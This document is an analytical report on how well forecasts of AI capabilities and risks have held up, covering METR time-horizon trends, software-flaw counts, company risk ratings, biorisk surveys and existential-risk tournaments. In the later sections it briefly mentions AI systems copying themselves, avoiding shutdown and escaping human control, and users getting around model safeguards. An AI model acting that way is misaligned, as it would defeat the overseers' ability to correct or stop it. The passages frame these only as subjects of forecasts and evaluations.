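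In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report METR's latest results, which come from a new set of tasks with many longer ones. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If the week is a 50% horizon, like METR's headline figures, it can't be compared directly with the panel's forecast of the 80% horizon. Analysts have roughly estimated the 80% horizon by converting Epoch AI's index into METR's units. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) cites and disputes their result of 26.7 hours on 1 September, which is nearly eight times the panel's median for the end of the year.

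### One extrapolation, six dates

Extrapolating a trend takes only simple arithmetic, but the result depends on which tests and years of data the forecaster uses. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2026 wanted to know when AI would reach a 50% horizon of 40 hours, one working week. METR had just revised its tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53. On the revised tasks, Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Forty hours is 2,400 minutes, 7.5 times as long, so reaching it would take about 2.9 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that is about 380 days after Opus 4.5's release, in December 2026.

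The forecaster could also have used the old tasks, on which Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, or fitted the trend to different years. The table uses METR's doubling times for each choice.

| Models used for the trend | Old tasks: doubling time | Old tasks: 40 hours reached | Revised tasks: doubling time | Revised tasks: 40 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2027 | 196 days | June 2027 |
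| Since 2023 | 165 days | April 2027 | 131 days | December 2026 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | October 2026 | 89 days | August 2026 |

The dates span eleven months. GPT-6 Astra, which Faisal credits with a horizon of about a working week, came out in September 2026, so trends fitted to the most recent models were the most accurate, and trends fitted to the whole record were nine or ten months late. Nobody could be sure in advance that the recent models would give the better forecast. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that the horizon might reach 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 138 minutes on the tasks METR used at the time.

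Uncertainty about the starting point matters as much as the choice of trend. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes, partly because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, the forecast date is April 2027 starting from the low end of that interval and July 2026 starting from the high end.

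The growth rate is more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If those times were consistently off by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift every date by about five months.

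Cotra made a real forecast of this kind in January 2026. Extending the long-run trend gave a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of the year, which Cotra raised to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with a likely range of 15 to 40. METR then estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. In March Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours by December. The working week in METR's November results is at the top of the January range and well below the March guess, although it comes from different tasks.

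Some trend forecasts have failed within months. Using data up to April 2026, one group of researchers predicted that models' time horizon on tasks done without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they put the new model's at probably 15 to 40 minutes. They could not be more precise because the model had nearly saturated their tests.

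### Does the record measure one thing?

Costa objects that a benchmark score depends not only on the model but also on the version of the test, the software around the model and the computing power the tester allows. A trend in scores shows progress in the models only if the other three stay the same or the analyst corrects for the changes. Costa tested this on seven systems that METR had measured on both its old and revised tasks. Each doubling of the horizon on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones, with a margin of error from 1.02 to 1.39. The figure would have been 1 if the revision had multiplied every horizon by the same factor. At 1.2, a horizon that doubles every 165 days on the old tasks would double every 137 days on the new ones, close to the 131 days that METR found. Much of the apparent acceleration between the two versions therefore came from the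 change of test.

The units are uncertain even within one version. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a small improvement can carry a system through that whole range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4, at the start of METR's post-2023 trend, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes on the revised tasks, so some of the early growth was through this easily crossed range.

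Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as a thermometer does, so claims of exponential growth don't have a clear meaning. Weather forecasters largely avoid this problem by converting their scores into days of lead time, which are a constant unit. METR's horizons are also measured in time, but in the time tasks take people, and Fithian found that this is unevenly related to how difficult the tasks are for AI.

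The scores may not carry over to ordinary work. Meteorologists can check rain and temperature forecasts separately from the anomaly correlation, but comparable checks on AI have only recently begun to appear. METR's November update included tasks that need judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though Faisal notes that the best model had risen from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

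Naam compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, which was about nine minutes. Naam discusses the objection that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would lower the real-world horizons.

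The gap's effect on forecasts depends on whether it is growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 131 days, real work would trail the benchmark by about 22 months, and a forecaster could add that delay. Naam finds that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, a correct forecast of METR's chart will be less informative each year about what AI can do at work. This record covers only four months at one company, though, and no longer one exists yet.

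Costa does not conclude that forecasting AI is impossible, and the good forecasts for 2025 are consistent with Costa's argument. Over one year, most of the benchmarks in the survey kept the same problems and scoring, so forecasters were predicting something close to a fixed quantity. Over five years, they would have to predict which tests will exist and how models will score on them. Costa asks forecasters to state the test version, how they linked it to earlier versions, the software and computing budget, and how they will score the forecast if the test changes.

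Costa's audit also recommends running a fixed panel of open-weight models on each new test, so that researchers could separate better models from easier tests. The panel would do for AI roughly what ERA5 does for weather. METR tried something similar in January, but it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its original record, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Open-weight models would remain available for later revisions because anyone can keep a copy. However, none of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's record had a time horizon from METR.

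## Forecasts of AI risks compared with both

Forecasts of AI capabilities mostly concern test results that arrive every few months. Forecasts of AI risks are more varied and fall into three kinds. Counted harms are frequent events, such as software flaws and break-ins by attackers using AI. Declared thresholds are points at which a company or outside evaluator announces that a model has become more dangerous. Catastrophes are events without precedent, such as AI causing human extinction, which could happen only once.

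| | Counted harms | Declared thresholds | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical question | How many software flaws will people report this year? | Will OpenAI rate a model's biological risk "high"? | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? |
| Wait for the outcome | Days to a year | Months to a few years | Decades |
| Basis for the forecast | Trends in past counts | Test scores and guesses about company decisions | Arguments that nobody can yet test |
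| Observations | Plentiful, but reporting habits change | A few tests per model | No past cases |
| Who records the outcome | Public registers | Mostly the companies | Nobody for decades |
| Closer to | Weather, with a less stable record | Politics | The hardest political questions |

### Harms frequent enough to count

Forecasters of software flaws get new outcomes almost as steadily as weather services do. A public register gives each newly reported flaw a number, and thousands are added every month. FIRST, a non-profit association of security teams, forecasts the yearly total with a statistical model based on past records. Its February forecast for 2026 had a median of 59,427 and a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). In June FIRST raised its forecast to nearly 70,000, according to SecurityBrief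 (2026). By 13 November the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026).

Google's researchers counted 10,740 new flaws in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. At that pace the year would end at about 117,000, at the top of FIRST's February interval. FIRST's median forecast would be off by about 57,000 and a forecast of no change from 2025 by about 69,000, which gives the median a skill of only 0.16. The 2025 total also came close to the top of FIRST's range for that year, which was 50,000 according to Computer Weekly.

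The forecasts missed partly because people changed how they find and report flaws. SecurityBrief reports that FIRST's researchers pointed to the use of AI to find flaws, a 449% rise in reports through the code-hosting site GitHub, and a large increase in the number of unregistered flaws that VulnCheck numbered, rather than to worse software. A weather service's hail forecasts would have a similar problem if thousands of new volunteers began reporting hail.

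Even scoring the forecast is difficult. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) found that the CVE total through April was 46% above FIRST's forecast, but used 43,757 as that forecast for the year. FIRST's published median was 59,427. If that figure is spread evenly over the year, the total through April was only about 4% above the forecast.

The number of flaws that attackers exploit is a better measure of harm. VulnCheck says the exploited share has stayed at about 1.4%, so the number would have doubled along with the total. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. VulnCheck's share implies about 1,400 by November, so the two organisations must be counting different things.

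Neither count shows how many attackers used AI. Google's researchers say only that attackers may be using AI to study software patches and work out how to attack unpatched systems. Scoring a forecast of AI-assisted break-ins would require knowing which tools each attacker used, and attackers have reasons to hide that.

### Risk levels that companies declare

AI Digest's survey at the end of 2024 also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025. The company rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas. Epoch AI reports the results.

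| Area | Change in question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void, because OpenAI dropped the category |

On the three questions that resolved, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' skill, and the score also depended on a decision by OpenAI, which removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Had the organisers counted the persuasion question as "no", the average would have been 0.23, and as "yes", 0.28.

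The forecasters were wrong about weapons partly because of how OpenAI defined its "high" rating. A model could earn it by either helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or giving substantial help to people with only basic training. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to devise new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But these respondents also doubted that models could give much help to people with basic training, though such help was enough on its own to earn the rating.

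Some respondents also expected OpenAI to avoid reporting a higher risk, just as some expected companies to hold back high scores on the hacking test.

### Biological risk

Forecasters have erred in both directions about AI and biology. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

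Most participants expected AI to match virologists on the test after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The mistake mattered because the experts' risk estimates depended on the test. Their median chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 was 0.3%, but 1.5% if AI matched the virologists.

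Forecasters made the opposite error when predicting what novices could do in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in rebuilding a virus, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from the summer of 2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the share of novices who would complete all three main tasks.

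| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Each group had about 76 people, so the actual percentages amount to five people in one group and four in the other. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but a 27% success rate would have meant about 20 successes in a group. The result applies only to the models available that summer.

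Together, the two studies suggest that AI passed the written test sooner than experts expected but helped beginners with practical work less than the experts expected. A forecaster who treated the test score as a measure of danger would have overestimated the risk, and one who relied only on the trial might miss what newer models can do.

### Estimates of catastrophe

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced the best-known estimates of catastrophic risk from AI. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the median estimates of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors.

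| Outcome caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimated probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. One way to choose between the estimates is to trust whoever was more accurate on questions that have already resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with the tournament's 38 resolved questions, but the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

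A link between short-run accuracy and estimates of extinction risk may still exist. Thirty-eight questions, several on the same subjects, can't separate good forecasters from lucky ones very well, and the tournament's most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. But given this result, nobody can claim that a good short-run record supports a particular estimate of that risk.

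Waiting will not settle the question soon either. Suppose a reader thinks the experts and the superforecasters are equally likely to be right about the chance of an AI catastrophe. If none happens by 2030, the reader should raise the probability that the superforecasters are right from 50% to only 50.1%, because both groups thought a catastrophe by then very unlikely. If none happens by 2100, that probability should be 53%. A catastrophe before 2100 would be much stronger evidence, raising the probability that the experts are right to 85%.

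The tournament's organisers tried to get around the delay with reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Forecasters who scored in the top fifth gave lower estimates of extinction by 2100, with a median of 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts, though only five experts were in that group. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another's views, and Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together. Reciprocal scoring is somewhat like ECMWF checking its forecasts against those of other centres instead of against the weather.

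Four months of discussion and payments for persuading others barely changed anyone's mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views once they no longer risked embarrassing feedback. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

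In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to spend eight weeks looking for questions, resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their minds. The worried group ended with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find dangerous abilities in AI systems, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

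Better forecasts of AI capabilities would not resolve much of the remaining disagreement. Both groups put the chance that AI will surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 at about 90%, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

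### How much the numbers depend on who answers

The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than which group answers it. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk six orders of magnitude lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that this probably affected the tournament's regular participants less, but acknowledged that researchers had barely studied forecasts of low probabilities.

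Recruitment and dropout may have skewed the sample of experts toward those who take AI risks more seriously than other experts do. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

AI systems now rival the best human forecasters on short-range questions, but they have not provided an independent estimate of AI risk. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the median was 5% and the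 middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

The models may agree because they drew on the same sources; 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect published estimates and the way developers trained the models. Averaging 241 models therefore can't remove an error that they all learned from the same human writing.

### Warnings that change the outcome

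When people take a warning about AI seriously, they may add safeguards, delay a model's release or pass a law. If the harm then doesn't happen, nobody can tell whether the warning was wrong or the response worked.

In Williams and colleagues' survey, the median expert put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

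If governments and companies did both and 2028 passed without an epidemic, the experts would have expected that, but so would anyone who thought the danger imaginary. It would also be weak evidence of whether the safeguards worked. If the yearly risk stayed constant, it would take about 270 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour a yearly risk of 0.4% over one of 1.25% by ten to one.

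Forecasters also revise their estimates of AI risk as people respond to that risk. In the 2023 project, three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to the issue. If policymakers paid less attention because estimates had fallen, that reason for lowering them would disappear.

The public response to AI is hard to predict. In the 2025 survey, the median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year. About 0.6% did, up from about 0.4%. Some respondents had expected fears about jobs and safety to cause a much larger jump.

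Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts of AI progress attract money and talent, which may speed up that progress. They compare this with Moore's Law, the prediction of steady growth in the power of computer chips. Gordon Moore said it became more or less self-fulfilling because companies believed they would fall behind unless they kept to it.

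Forecasters can partly avoid the problem by giving a separate probability for each response, as in the epidemic survey. Researchers can then score only the forecast for the response people choose.

### Proposals for faster feedback

Sarma and colleagues want frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones that are 6 to 24 months away. Organisers would track which kinds of forecaster do best and give those forecasters' long-range predictions more weight. The proposal rests partly on an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Steinhardt's predictions and those of a crowd on Metaculus were the best calibrated, while a group of superforecasters underestimated progress the most. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

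At 100 questions a year, such tournaments would need more than four years to reach the 440 independent questions calculated earlier for political forecasts. They could find large differences sooner. They would be most useful for counted harms and thresholds, where the questions resemble those that forecasters would later face.

Some questions are also unsafe to ask openly. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes tournaments that combine scored short-term forecasts with questions about existential risk, and includes a section on managing hazardous information. The 2022 tournament's organisers left engineered pathogens out of the main contest because their funders worried about spreading such information, and asked about these pathogens in a private survey afterwards.

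Incident reporting would give forecasters of AI harms more outcomes to learn from. If companies had to report break-ins, loss of control over AI systems and similar events under fixed rules, forecasters could score monthly predictions much as they can for software flaws. As with software flaws, a rise in reports may mean more harm, more searching or a new reporting rule, so an incident register would need to record how people found each incident and keep its definitions stable. It would also need to measure AI use, since twice as many incidents among four times as many users would mean less risk for each user.

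Independent testing would help most with thresholds. Sarma and colleagues recommend that organisations outside the AI companies keep writing new tests and withhold some from developers. They cite the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath as a warning. OpenAI paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, and this became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. An outside evaluator that defined its own risk levels could also prevent a company from voiding a forecast by dropping a risk category.

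The Active Site trial is a good model for such tests because it had a control group and researchers collected forecasts before anyone knew the result. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. Their estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result.

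Repeating the same trial every year would create a record that forecasters could learn from. After seeing the result of the 2025 trial, the forecasters expected 11% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2030. Distinguishing 11% from a 5% success rate without AI would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as in 2025.

### Whether skill carries over to rare events

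The main objection to all these proposals is that people who forecast frequent events well may be no better at forecasting rare ones. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that good calibration on short-term, well-defined questions doesn't guarantee it on distant, vague ones. Rain forecasters in St. Louis gave excellent probabilities for a single gauge but poor ones for the area around it, and that is a much smaller change of subject than going from software flaws to human extinction.

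The biology forecasts show the same difficulty. Parry and colleagues found that the 15 people who best predicted the trial put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters. The middle half of all estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Accuracy on the trial therefore did little to narrow the disagreement about the outbreak.

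Supporters of the proposals can answer that forecasters could practise on many different unlikely events. If they gave each of 1,000 independent events a 0.3% chance, about three should happen, and if ten did, they would know their estimates were too low. This could correct a general habit of overestimating or underestimating the chance of rare events. But the kinds of events that organisers could collect by the thousand usually have past frequencies to start from, and an AI catastrophe has none.

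Small incidents could provide such a starting point if their frequency were a reliable guide to the frequency of large ones. Seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes happen from the number of small ones because earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. Nobody knows whether AI harms follow a similar pattern. A long record of AI-assisted thefts might be of little use for estimating the chance that AI systems escape human control, which 88% of the answers in Kauk's study named as the most likely cause of a catastrophe.
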